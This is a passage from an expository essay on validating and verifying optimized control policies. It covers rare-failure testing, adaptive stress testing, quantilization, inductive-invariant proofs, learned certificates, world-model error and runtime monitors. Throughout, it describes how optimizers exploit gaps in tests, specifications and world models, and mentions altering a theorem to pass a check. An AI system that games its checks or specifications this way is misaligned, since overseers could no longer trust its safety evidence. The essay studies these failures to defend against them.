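| Find one failure of the car | 1,000 | 5 |
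| Find one failure of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the car's failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Developers trained the humanoid for fewer than 300,000 episodes. If they had then tested it on the same number of random episodes, they would still have had more than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

Random testing was also a poor way to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared fifty versions of the humanoid policy saved during training, and 36 of them passed every random test, so the tests couldn't distinguish between those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

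Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions from which the agent had failed during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the humanoid agents, even though that agent still failed from other starting conditions. They explain that an agent may learn to handle the particular cases it trained on while keeping the underlying fault. Adding failures to a fixed test suite has the same weakness.

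A related weakness is that the predictor works only if the final agent fails in ways that resemble its predecessors' failures, an assumption Uesato and colleagues state openly. An optimizer that finds a new loophole late in training would violate it, and the predictor might then assign low risk to the starts that lead to failure. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But at a failure rate of one in a hundred million, the random tests would contribute very little.

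### Adversarial traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses importance sampling to test a self-driving car in traffic. Most of the surrounding cars behave like those in recorded traffic, but at certain moments a neural network can make one of them cut in or brake in front of the car under test. Each such moment has a ratio, which is the probability of that car's action in recorded traffic divided by its probability under the network, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios.

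Very few moments of highway driving affect whether there will be a crash, which makes this network hard to train. Feng and colleagues kept only those critical moments in the training data and joined them together. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause more crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 0.3% of runs with adversarial traffic and in about one in six million runs with ordinary traffic. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 91,000 runs on average with adversarial traffic and 190 million with ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and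 117 on the other, and estimated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each.

The same experiments show how such a method can mislead. In one variant, the network learned from runs it had generated itself, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues could recognize the error because they had also simulated 234 million ordinary runs. Developers who need adversarial tests because they cannot simulate that many ordinary runs could not check their results this way.

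### Adaptive stress testing

Estimating a failure rate and finding a failure are different tasks. Developers who want to repair a policy need examples of failures, preferably ones likely to happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely way a system can fail.

The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem. A second agent, the adversary, controls everything in the simulator that would otherwise be random, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. Lee and colleagues call these events disturbances and use a probability model to give the likelihood of each one. At every step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. It gets a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure and a penalty if the run ends safely. The penalty equals the miss distance, which measures how close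 the system came to failing.

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary gets a higher reward for a more likely sequence of disturbances. With a large enough bonus, the adversary does best by causing a failure first and then looking for a more probable one. The miss distance guides the search before it finds a failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one.

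Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 simulated encounters, running 2,000 simulations for each, and found failures in 18. In several of those 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the first warning, so a pilot who had been told to climb was by then below the other aircraft.

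The encounters began from positions likely to lead to a collision, and the adversary then chose the worst plausible disturbances, so the result of 18 in 100 does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. The failures are certain, however, at least in the simulator, where Lee and colleagues could replay each one exactly from the list of random seeds that produced it. A variant of the method searches for scenarios in which a new system fails and an older one does not, which is useful to developers who have just replaced one policy with another.

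Adaptive stress testing remains in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same kind of search for testing ship systems whose internal workings the testers cannot inspect.

This approach also helps with choices that have no natural probabilities, such as when a person steps into the cart's aisle. Random tests rarely hit the one dangerous moment, but if the cart passes closer to the person when the step is timed nearer to that moment, a search guided by distance can find it much sooner. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, add that testers should limit the adversary, since a vehicle that can break traffic laws or drive backward on a highway will cause collisions that no policy could avoid. They train adversaries that react to the tested policy. A recorded failure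 is a fixed sequence of moves and may stop working when the policy changes, but a reactive adversary can often find a new violation without being retrained.

### When a search finds nothing

In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed a failure or none existed. They note that such searches generally cannot prove the absence of failures. A search also gives no bound on the failure rate, because the adversary does not draw its scenarios from a known distribution.

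Later work found failures that earlier searches had missed. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road, and withheld the distance between them from the search. Without this guidance, an adversary can learn to choose only likely disturbances, because those earn a reward at every step, and may never reach a collision. Their algorithm, which was designed for problems with few rewards, found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods had been unable to solve, so a tester relying on those methods might have concluded that the car was safe.

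A guided search could be no better than random sampling at finding the cart's ten unsafe positions. This would happen if the policy goes round the shelf with plenty of room from every neighboring position, which leaves no near misses for the search to follow. An optimizer produces isolated failures like these when it can treat each tested scenario as a special case. Guided search works much better when failures are clustered and surrounded by near misses, as they were for the aircraft.

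A policy that passes the hardest scenarios can still fail easier ones, so concentrating on the hardest, as testers sometimes do, does not avoid this problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports experiments with eight autopilots in which a car could pass the most critical version of a test and fail a less critical one. Engineers can often infer that hardware that survives the worst case will survive milder ones, but that inference generally does not hold for driving systems.

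Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, also warn that results under adversarial conditions may not predict performance in ordinary ones. They study how to choose among the many policies that a training run produces after its reward has levelled off, which developers usually do by trial and error. Their method uses the simulator's results to compute the worst average performance under any moderate reweighting of the states. They report that this figure predicted walking robots' performance in the laboratory better than the simulator's own average did.

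The definition of "moderate" matters a great deal for rare failures. Khor and Weng in effect limit the average of the density ratio over the states encountered in deployment, while the earlier bound limits its maximum. Suppose a policy fails in 0.0003 of its tests. If the maximum ratio is 2, the failure rate in deployment can at most double. If only the average is limited to 2, the failure rate can rise to about 0.018, nearly sixty times the test result. This is possible because rare failures can become much more common without raising the average much.

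There is also some disagreement about which failures are worth finding. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) argues that failures in realistic scenarios often matter more than artificial edge cases because they are more likely to happen after deployment. Prioritizing realistic scenarios is a sensible use of engineers' time when scenarios arise by chance, but less so if an attacker can choose the scenario or an optimizer has concentrated its violations in scenarios testers consider unrealistic.

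### Property-based testing

Another obstacle described in the same paper is that testers often have no dependable rule for deciding whether a run was acceptable. Property-based testing makes such rules easier to write. A programmer states a property that should hold for every input, rather than listing inputs with their correct outputs, and a program generates inputs to search for a counterexample. For the cart, the property could be that it always stays at least half a meter from the shelf, whatever its starting position and load.

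Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues for this approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, drawing on experience maintaining Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python with about a million users. The talk distinguishes four levels: properties, which should always or never hold; the specification, which describes what a system does; the implementation, which does it; and the real world. A formal argument can fail at any gap between these levels. Hypothesis checks properties directly against the implementation, so its users do not have to write a full specification.

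Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio but objects to exaggerated claims for it, partly because network weights are so hard to reason about. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes the combination of world model, specification and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, saying it only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see that effort spent on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

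One of the talk's examples is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that each sequence they produce is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does, so Hatfield-Dodds considers such a proof far beyond present science.

The complaint about world models applies equally to tests in a simulator. The stronger argument for testing is practical. A developer can write one property in a few minutes and test a policy of any size against it, without knowing anything about the policy's internal structure. Dalrymple and colleagues would count such a property as a safety specification, though a very partial one, and a policy can satisfy it and still be dangerous in other ways.

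A violation found this way is conclusive. A clean run is weaker evidence than the same number of fresh tests, unless the generator draws inputs with the same frequencies as deployment. If it doesn't, the developers need to know the density ratio between the two distributions to derive a bound. Hypothesis can also go beyond sampling by using a solver to verify some programs.

### Quantilization

All of these methods look for faults in a policy that an optimizer has already produced. Quantilization limits the optimizer instead. Jessica Taylor introduced it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. An ordinary optimizer picks the option with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as the actions a person might take, ranks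 them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

With *q* = 0.01, for instance, the quantilizer considers only the best 1% of the trusted distribution. Each option in that group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other option becomes impossible. In general, no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the density ratio *C* between the two is at most 1/*q*. It follows that

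expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

This holds for any cost that is never negative, including harms that nobody thought to include in the score. An ordinary optimizer may always pick the one option with an enormous hidden cost, however rare that option originally was. Taylor proves that no other method with the same cap on costs achieves a higher expected score.

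A similar limit applies to the more familiar procedure of drawing 100 policies independently from a trusted source and keeping the fastest. The expected cost is at most 100 times that of a single draw, because the policy developers keep is one of the 100.

Fresh tests can supply the missing number in the formula, the source's average failure rate. Suppose a trusted source generates cart policies by imitating careful human drivers, with small variations. The developers draw a new policy from the source for each of three million runs, see no failures, and conclude with 95% confidence that the source's average failure rate is at most one in a million. If they then choose a policy with a 0.01-quantilizer, its expected failure rate is at most one in 10,000. They don't have to test the chosen policy or anticipate how it might exploit its score to get this limit. But it is a hundred times the source's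 limit, and they would need to test the chosen policy itself to improve on it.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the quantilizer makes many separate choices. Choosing each of twenty actions from the better half of the trusted distribution raises the cap to 2^20, or about a million, because some harmful sequence could consist entirely of actions from the better half. Quantilizing once over whole policies avoids this multiplication. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of trusted distribution. If that distribution were uniform over all possible lists of a million choices, the typical policy would cut the corner from half of the positions, and a cap based on that failure rate would be worthless.

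The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* works out when quantilization is preferable to its alternatives. It divides an option's value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part can only be harmful and the harm has no limit, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If the hidden harm has a known maximum, the designer may do better to pick the highest-scoring option and accept that loss. If the hidden part can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only pure imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard the rare benefits that had offset the harms. The post leaves the question of whether useful tasks meet the conditions for quantilization to future experiments.

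The cap also limits how much developers can gain from optimization. Neural network training is valuable because it finds policies that would almost never turn up in a random sample. If only one policy in a billion from the trusted source is good enough to use, *q* must be about one in a billion, and the expected cost can be up to a billion times that of the source.

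## The case for proof over every state

Quantilization makes a policy safer by restricting the optimizer. Developers can instead let the optimizer search without restriction and accept only a policy that they can prove safe.

For the warehouse cart, the proof would have to show that the policy keeps the required clearance from each of the 1,000,000 starting positions. If the cart cuts the corner from even one position, the theorem is false, however rarely the cart starts there. A policy with one such position would pass 10,000 fresh tests 99% of the time. But a sound verifier, which never accepts a false claim, will not accept it. The fastest policy the verifier can accept is the one that goes round the shelf from every position.

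A proof over every state doesn't need some of the corrections that weaken test results. If the developers try a million policies and prove one safe, the other 999,999 don't affect the proof. With tests, trying that many raised the bound on the failure rate from 0.0003 to 0.0017. The density ratio doesn't matter either, because a policy that is safe from every start is safe under any mixture of starts. The proof would also fail for a policy that cuts the corner only when its battery is partly used, as long as the model includes the battery charge.

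A sound verifier can still fail to approve a safe policy because it runs out of time or cannot find a proof. Developers lose some good policies this way, but these failures do not let an unsafe one through.

### Inductive invariants

A proof can cover infinitely many states because it can reason about one step at a time. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, set out the standard method. The developers look for a set of states, called an inductive invariant, that meets three conditions:

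1. It contains every starting state.
2. Every step that begins inside the set also ends inside it.
3. It contains no unsafe state.

The first condition means that the agent starts inside the set. The second keeps it there after any number of steps, and the third means that it is always safe.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the example of a car driving towards a fixed obstacle. Suppose its brakes slow it by 6 meters per second every second, but wind and slope can raise or lower that rate by up to 1, so the designers can count on only 5. A car travelling at speed *v* then needs at most *v*²/10 meters to stop, or 40 meters at 20 meters per second. The proposed invariant is the set of states in which the gap to the obstacle exceeds *v*²/10.

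At least once a second, the policy chooses whether to brake or accelerate. Accelerating raises the speed by at most 3 meters per second each second, including the disturbance. The policy may accelerate only if the gap would still be longer than the stopping distance one second later. From 20 meters per second, the car would cover up to 21.5 meters in that second and reach up to 23 meters per second. It would then need up to 52.9 meters to stop, so the policy may accelerate only if the gap is more than 74.4 meters.

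All three conditions hold. The designers meet the first by allowing only starts with a long enough gap. For the second, suppose the car brakes as weakly as the model permits. In the first second from 20 meters per second, it covers 17.5 meters, and its stopping distance falls from 40 meters to 22.5, also by 17.5. The gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the gap remains longer. If the brakes work better, the stopping distance shrinks faster than the gap. If the car accelerates, the policy's rule guarantees a long enough gap. The third condition holds because a gap greater than *v*²/10 is greater than zero.

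These few lines cover every speed, every gap, every permitted disturbance and a drive of any length. Finding the right set is the difficult part. The set of all states in which the car has not yet hit the obstacle fails the second condition, because a car moving at 20 meters per second with a gap of 1 meter will crash whatever it does.

### Leaving room for an optimizer

The braking proof requires only that the car brake whenever the gap is too short for accelerating, however the policy makes its choices. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use this freedom to verify neural policies. They first prove that a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, is safe. They then prove that the network chooses a permitted action in every state inside the invariant. Within the envelope, training can optimize the network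 for comfort or energy use. If the network accelerates when the car is moving at 20 meters per second with a gap of 70 meters, the second proof fails, even if the network chooses a permitted action in every other state.

Fulton and Platzer describe a way to impose the same limits during training. A monitor derived from the proof removes forbidden actions from the options before the learning algorithm chooses. They report a theorem that the learned policy will never violate the specification as long as the equations of motion are accurate.

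Checking a network together with its surroundings may be too much for any one tool, so Zhou and Tripakis split the second condition in two. A tool for neural networks proves which actions the network can choose in each part of the invariant, and a general logic solver proves that those actions keep the system inside it. In their example, a counter should run from 0 to 3 and then reset, and the network outputs −1 to count up and 1 to reset. The statement linking the two proofs must specify that the network outputs −1 from 0 to 2 and 1 at 3. If it said only that the output is always −1 or 1, it would allow −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4. Such methods work in principle for any network, but how large a network they can handle is a separate question.

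### Proof over every choice by others

The braking example assigned no probabilities to the disturbance, and the proof covered every permitted value. Fulton and Platzer recommend this treatment even for disturbances known to be uncommon. They point out that a disturbance with a 5% probability may occur during a long drive. If it has a 5% chance of occurring each second, it is 99% likely to occur within 100 seconds. Designers who ignored the disturbance in the example would calculate a stopping distance of 33 meters instead of 40 for a car traveling at 20 meters per second. A car that started braking 35 meters from the obstacle could then hit it.

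A nondeterministic model lists possible choices without giving their probabilities. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, distinguishes "demonic" choices, which are assumed to go against the policy, from "angelic" ones, which the designer controls. The proof has to show that a single policy works against every sequence of demonic choices. Showing that each sequence has some policy that works would be much easier, but that policy might depend on moves the other agents haven't made yet.

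An inductive invariant makes this kind of proof manageable. For the person near the cart, who has ten possible movements at each of twenty steps, the second condition requires only that each of the ten movements, from any state in the invariant, leads to a state that is also in the invariant. The result then covers all 10^20 sequences of movements.

Nondeterminism also helps with agents who react to the policy, such as human drivers confused by a new driving policy. If the model lets drivers do anything within stated limits, a proof covers these reactions too.

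The disadvantage of proof over every state is excessive caution. If the model let a person appear directly in front of the cart at any moment, no moving cart could be proved safe. So the developers have to rule out some behavior, for instance by assuming that people walk no faster than 2 meters per second, and the theorem does not apply when somebody runs.

### Bounds on the probability of failure

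When a system cannot avoid every failure, developers can try to prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. For a model with finitely many states, probabilistic model checking calculates such a bound. The failure probability is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state, it is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. If another agent chooses what happens next, the calculation uses the worst choice.

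Suppose the cart skids on a corner with probability 0.001 on a dry floor and 0.01 on a wet one, and one skid in a hundred hits the shelf. The probability of a collision at each corner is then 0.00001 if the floor is dry and 0.0001 if it is wet. The model does not specify when the cleaner mops, so the proved bound is 0.0001 per corner, or about 1% over 100 corners, for any cleaning schedule.

Models with infinitely many states need something more like an invariant. Abate describes certificates called supermartingales, which assign each state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. This number must not increase on average from one step to the next. If it starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001, because a higher probability would push the average above 0.001.

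For example, suppose a cart drifts as it drives along an aisle. Each second it moves 10 centimeters away from the forbidden zone with probability 2/3, or 10 centimeters towards it with probability 1/3. Let the certificate's value be (1/2)^*k* when the cart is *k* such moves from the zone. The average value one second later is

(2/3) × (1/2)^(*k*+1) + (1/3) × (1/2)^(*k*−1) = (1/2)^*k*,

so it does not increase. A cart that starts ten moves away has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever entering the zone, however long it drives. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that computes a proved lower bound on the probability that a random system never reaches an undesirable state.

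Unlike the statistical bound from clean rollouts, these bounds do not have a 5% chance of being wrong about the model. But an optimizer can still find a policy that fails as often as a bound allows. If the theorem limits only the average failure rate over all starting positions to 0.0003, a policy can still satisfy it while cutting the corner from 300 of the million positions. The density ratio then matters again, because those positions may be more common in deployment. A bound that holds separately for each starting position prevents this.

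### Counterexample-guided synthesis

So far, the designers have had to supply the policy and the invariant themselves. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a common way to produce both automatically. A learner proposes a policy and a certificate, a function that marks out the invariant. The verifier checks the certificate's conditions over all states. If it finds a state that breaks one of them, this counterexample goes into the training data and the learner tries again. The loop ends when the verifier finds a proof or time runs out.

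In the braking example, the learner might first propose that the gap should exceed the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. The verifier could return a speed of 20 meters per second and a gap of 31 meters. After a second of the weakest braking, the gap would be 13.5 meters and the speed 15 meters per second, but the rule requires 22.5 meters at that speed. The learner might then try *v*²/12, the stopping distance when nothing weakens the brakes. The verifier could return the same speed with a gap of 34 meters. A second later the gap would be 16.5 meters, but the rule requires 18.75. If the learner then proposes *v*²/10, no counterexample exists.

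Both counterexamples describe a car that could crash, but a counterexample is not always a real failure. A proposed invariant may include states that the policy never reaches from any permitted start. If a counterexample depends on such a state, the certificate needs correcting, but the policy may be fine.

The loop resembles adding failures to a test suite, since both let the optimizer learn from its own failures, but the loop finishes only when the verifier can find no more. Suppose the learner is as flexible as the memorizing cart and repairs only the one position the verifier returns each round. The loop might need 990,000 rounds, and developers who run out of time before then have no proof. With a fixed suite, the same learner would soon pass every test with a policy that breaks the rule from almost every position.

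Training on counterexamples alone may therefore be inefficient. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a verifier for neural networks, notes that it is still difficult to produce an easily verified network this way. It recommends certified training, in which the verifier calculates an upper limit on how badly a condition could fail anywhere in a region of states. Training then reduces that limit, so each adjustment can correct failures throughout the region.

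The verifier's upper bound can be too high, but it is never lower than the worst actual violation in the region, so if training reduces it to zero, the region contains no violations. A bound of zero therefore rules out the usual risk of optimizing a policy directly against a safety measure, which is that the policy scores well without being safe (Goodhart's law).

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) warns that a learned certificate carries no guarantee until somebody verifies it, because a neural network only approximates the function it should represent. The theorem must also stay the same throughout, since changing it would be an easy way to pass the check without making anything safer. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose certificates and a solver or the proof checker Lean to check them. Its loop reports failures back to the language model but cannot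 alter the theorem.

### Chess rules and chess policies

One argument for proof is that the world may be simpler than a policy that acts well in it. Joar Skalse, one of the guaranteed-safe framework's two lead authors, illustrates this with chess. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program in *n* moves or fewer. They could ask people to play against it many times and look for ways to win, then train the program against those. This would give only a weak guarantee, because the players may miss some winning strategies.

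Skalse proposes instead to train a separate network to predict what the rules of chess allow. The developers could estimate statistically how often this network is wrong, and then prove that, under the rules it has learned, no opponent can win in *n* moves. The proof has to cover every sequence of moves the opponent could choose. With about thirty legal moves per turn, there are about 24 million sequences of five moves. Skalse concedes that the learned rules will probably contain errors and that the program might exploit them, but considers the guarantee much stronger and its assumptions easier to audit.

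Dalrymple and colleagues make the same comparison, and add that the axioms of Euclidean geometry are far easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. But they regard it as an empirical question whether an understandable world model or an understandable policy is easier to build in a given domain.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write the rules of games as computer programs. A program passed if it reproduced every move in a sample of random games. For small games with complete written rules, the programs that passed were also correct in the positions that a game-playing algorithm searched, which is some evidence for Skalse's premise.

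The result was different when the written rules omitted a tiebreak that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without the tiebreak could match every sampled move and still be more than 98% accurate in the positions the algorithm searched. An algorithm that planned with the incomplete rules won 40.4% of its games, while one that used the full rules won 49.5%. The language model did not infer the missing rule when it was shown more example games.

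The experiment weakens the statistical part of Skalse's argument more than the auditing part. The program had a low error rate in random games even though it lacked an important rule, but someone who knew the game could have noticed the omission by reading the program. Aguilar Martín likewise concludes that completing the written rules works better than adding examples.

### Proof against adversaries

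Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, accepts that testing is often good enough. If people use a system much as the testers did, the test results give an upper bound on how often it will fail, and developers can repair software when a fault appears. Omohundro thinks this is why formal methods are rare in software and more common in hardware, where later repairs are much more expensive.

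Rare faults matter more when a system has attackers, because attackers search for the unusual inputs that nobody tested, such as an odd character that breaks a program or a very long message that overflows the memory set aside for it. Finding such inputs has required considerable skill, and Omohundro expects AI to make that skill widely available. A proof can cover every action open to a specified class of attackers. One way is to divide those actions into regions, eliminate each region proved safe, and subdivide the rest.

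Omohundro also values proofs because people can check them without trusting whoever produced them. An untrusted AI could supply a design and a proof that the design meets a precise specification. Anyone could then run a small, trusted checker on the proof. Readers of a clean test report have to trust the testers, because the report's value depends on how they chose the tests and how many policies they tried.

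Omohundro goes further and argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. The theorem covers only properties that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms, so a system might be safe in the intended structure without being provably safe. Even if a proof exists, developers may not find it. Fulton and Platzer note that no algorithm can decide safety for every program of the kind they study, so developers combine automated search with manual work.

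### Specifications that a policy can fully satisfy

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to have a maximum, which matters because of Goodhart's law. If a reward has no maximum, an optimizer can always gain from a more extreme policy, and a measure is most likely to stop tracking what it stood for when policies are extreme. If the specification is that the cart never breaks the clearance rule, every policy that meets it scores 1, the maximum, and the optimizer can gain nothing more from it.

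Even when a score has a maximum, an optimizer can keep searching for a higher score if no policy can reach that maximum. For example, if the score is the probability of avoiding a collision and some risk is unavoidable, the optimizer can always search for a policy that raises it from 0.999 to 0.9999. Developers can avoid this by setting a threshold and accepting any policy that reaches it. The permissible range in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition can serve as this threshold.

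The argument works best when nothing else is being optimized. The cart's developers also reward speed, even after a policy has met the specification. The optimizer will then select the fastest provably safe policy, which may pass the shelf at exactly the minimum distance. The proof still holds for this policy, but the developers are relying heavily on the clearance rule being right, and a weak rule would put people at risk.

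### What "every" covers

A proof over every state covers only the states in the world model. If the cart's model has no variable for the height of its load, the theorem does not rule out a tall load hitting a beam. Including impossible behavior in the model is harmless, since it only makes the proof more demanding than it needs to be. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend that the model include too many of the system's possible effects rather than too few.

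The proof also covers only the stated property. A cart that always keeps its distance from the shelf may still drop its load.

The proof covers a mathematical description of the policy, not the implementation that the machine runs. The braking proof assumes that the controller makes a new choice at least once a second. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 meters per second with a 75-meter gap, so the policy may accelerate. If the computer is slow and makes the next choice after 1.2 seconds, the gap could be down to 48.8 meters when the car needs 55.7 meters to stop. Hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

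### Allowing for errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for model error with the term (1 − ε)^*n*, where ε is an upper limit on the model's chance of being wrong at any one of *n* steps. The term multiplies together the chances that the model is right at each step, so it depends heavily on the length of the run.

With ε = 0.0001, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001. The allowable ε falls to zero as the number of steps grows without limit, so a proof that holds for a drive of any length, such as the one for the braking car, supports much weaker claims about a real car.

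*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact version. If two probabilistic models match to within ε at every step from every pair of corresponding states, the probability of any event over *k* steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. The paper includes an example where the difference equals this limit, so the limit cannot be improved without further assumptions. If developers prove that a model's failure probability is 0.001 over 1,000 steps and ε is 0.0001, the true probability could be as high as 0.096.

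Both results apply only if ε holds in the states the policy visits. Developers are more likely to have an average error rate, measured by comparing the model with reality in randomly chosen states. Suppose the model is wrong in only 0.01% of states, including one where a narrow passage wrongly appears wide enough for the cart. A policy optimized for speed may send the cart through that passage on every run. The formula would then give about 90% for a run of 1,000 steps, although every run breaks the rule.

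A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that such opportunities are hard to exclude. If a finite model does not rank a sufficiently rich set of policies exactly in their true order, it will reverse at least one pair, even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies. The paper also gives a limit on the size of the reversal. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1 and the model's error is at most δ in every state, the limit is roughly 100δ when planning about 10 steps ahead and 10,000δ when planning about 100 steps ahead. The theorem does not show that an optimizer will find a harmful reversal, and the paper describes small, rare reversals as unlikely to matter for safety.

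In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a planner ran into an error in its world model that random tests can easily miss. A simulated cart could earn a small reward on its left or a large one on its right, but a wall that was missing from the model blocked the way to the large reward. In the rarest case tested, a random run touched the wall with probability 0.0024, so 100 random runs would have missed it about 79% of the time. The planner, which chose its actions using the model, drove right and got stuck against the wall in every episode. Only about 2% of its queries to the model fell in the region where random checks could be shown to catch the error.

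These results suggest measuring ε in the states the optimized policy reaches. In another of Aguilar Martín's experiments, a faulty game model passed all 8,156 comparisons in 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. This check requires a trusted planner and access to the real game, and developers of physical systems may have neither before deployment.

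They can also check the model while the system is running. Fulton and Platzer derive monitors that compare each observed movement with the equations in the proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose handing control to a trusted backup system when such a check fails. This works only if there is still time to act. If a car's brakes slow it by 4 meters per second every second instead of the expected 5, it needs 50 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, and a monitor that detects this with 45 meters left cannot prevent the crash.

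## The case that proof moves exploitation to the specification

A policy can be dangerous even if the world model is exact and the proof is valid, because the specification may leave something out. Some critics of formal verification expect optimizers to exploit such omissions much as they exploit gaps in a test suite.

### A proved policy that hits the shelf

Suppose the warehouse cart carries a long load that sticks out behind it. The developers were thinking of the front bumper when they wrote the clearance rule, so it only requires the front of the cart to stay at least half a meter from the shelf. The world model tracks the load correctly, but the rule doesn't cover it.

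From each of the 1,000,000 starting positions, the cart now has three options. A wide turn takes 12 seconds and keeps everything clear of the shelf. A sharp turn takes 10 seconds and keeps the front clear, but the load swings into the shelf. Cutting the corner takes 8 seconds and brings the front too close. A proof of the rule excludes cutting the corner from any start, but it allows the sharp turn. The fastest policy the developers can prove therefore turns sharply from every start, so the load hits the shelf on every run.

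Let S be the set of policies proved to meet the specification and T the set of safe policies. Suppose S contains an unsafe policy that scores higher than every policy in T. The best policy in S scores at least as high as this unsafe policy, so it cannot belong to T. An optimizer that finds the best policy in S will therefore select an unsafe policy with a valid proof. In the example, S contains 2^1,000,000 policies, one for each way of assigning wide and sharp turns to the starting positions. T contains only the policy that always turns wide, which is the slowest policy in S.

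The argument fails if the rule is strict enough that every policy in S is safe. It also fails if the unsafe policies in S score no better than the safe ones, or if the optimizer is too weak to find them.

### The same rule in a test suite

Automated tests that use the flawed rule have the same problem. The cart that always turns sharply would pass any number of new tests, because its front never comes too close to the shelf.

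A policy proved to meet a rule will pass every test of that rule in the same world model. An optimizer that only has to pass tests can therefore choose any policy in S, as well as policies that break the rule where nobody tested. With the fixed suite of 10,000 starts, the fastest passing policy would turn sharply from those starts and cut the corner from the other 990,000. Requiring a proof stops the optimizer from gaining speed by cutting the corner, so it gains speed from sharp turns instead. In this sense proof moves the exploitation to the specification, but the specification already had this flaw before a proof was required.

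A person watching the rollouts might do better, since people can object to things that no written rule forbids. In this example, watching one run would be enough. If the load hit the shelf from only 1% of starts, someone would have to watch about 300 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Watching is too slow to find very rare failures, but it can reveal a mistake in the specification that a proof and an automated test would both miss. Developers who stop watching rollouts once they have a proof lose this check.

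### Constraints and rewards

The clearance rule is a pass/fail constraint, so an optimizer gains nothing more from it once a policy satisfies it. But the developers also reward speed, which favors sharp turns even when the cart satisfies the rule.

Removing the reward would not make the cart safe either. All the policies in S would then tie, and one picked at random would turn sharply from about half the starting positions.

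In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a theorem from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features and improving any of them uses up limited resources. According to the theorem, maximizing a score that counts only some of the features drives all the others to their lowest possible values, because any resources used on them could have raised the score instead.

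In Neth's example, the features are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. True value is *x* + *y*, but the score counts only happiness. Maximizing the score yields about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If the world started with 2 units of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25.

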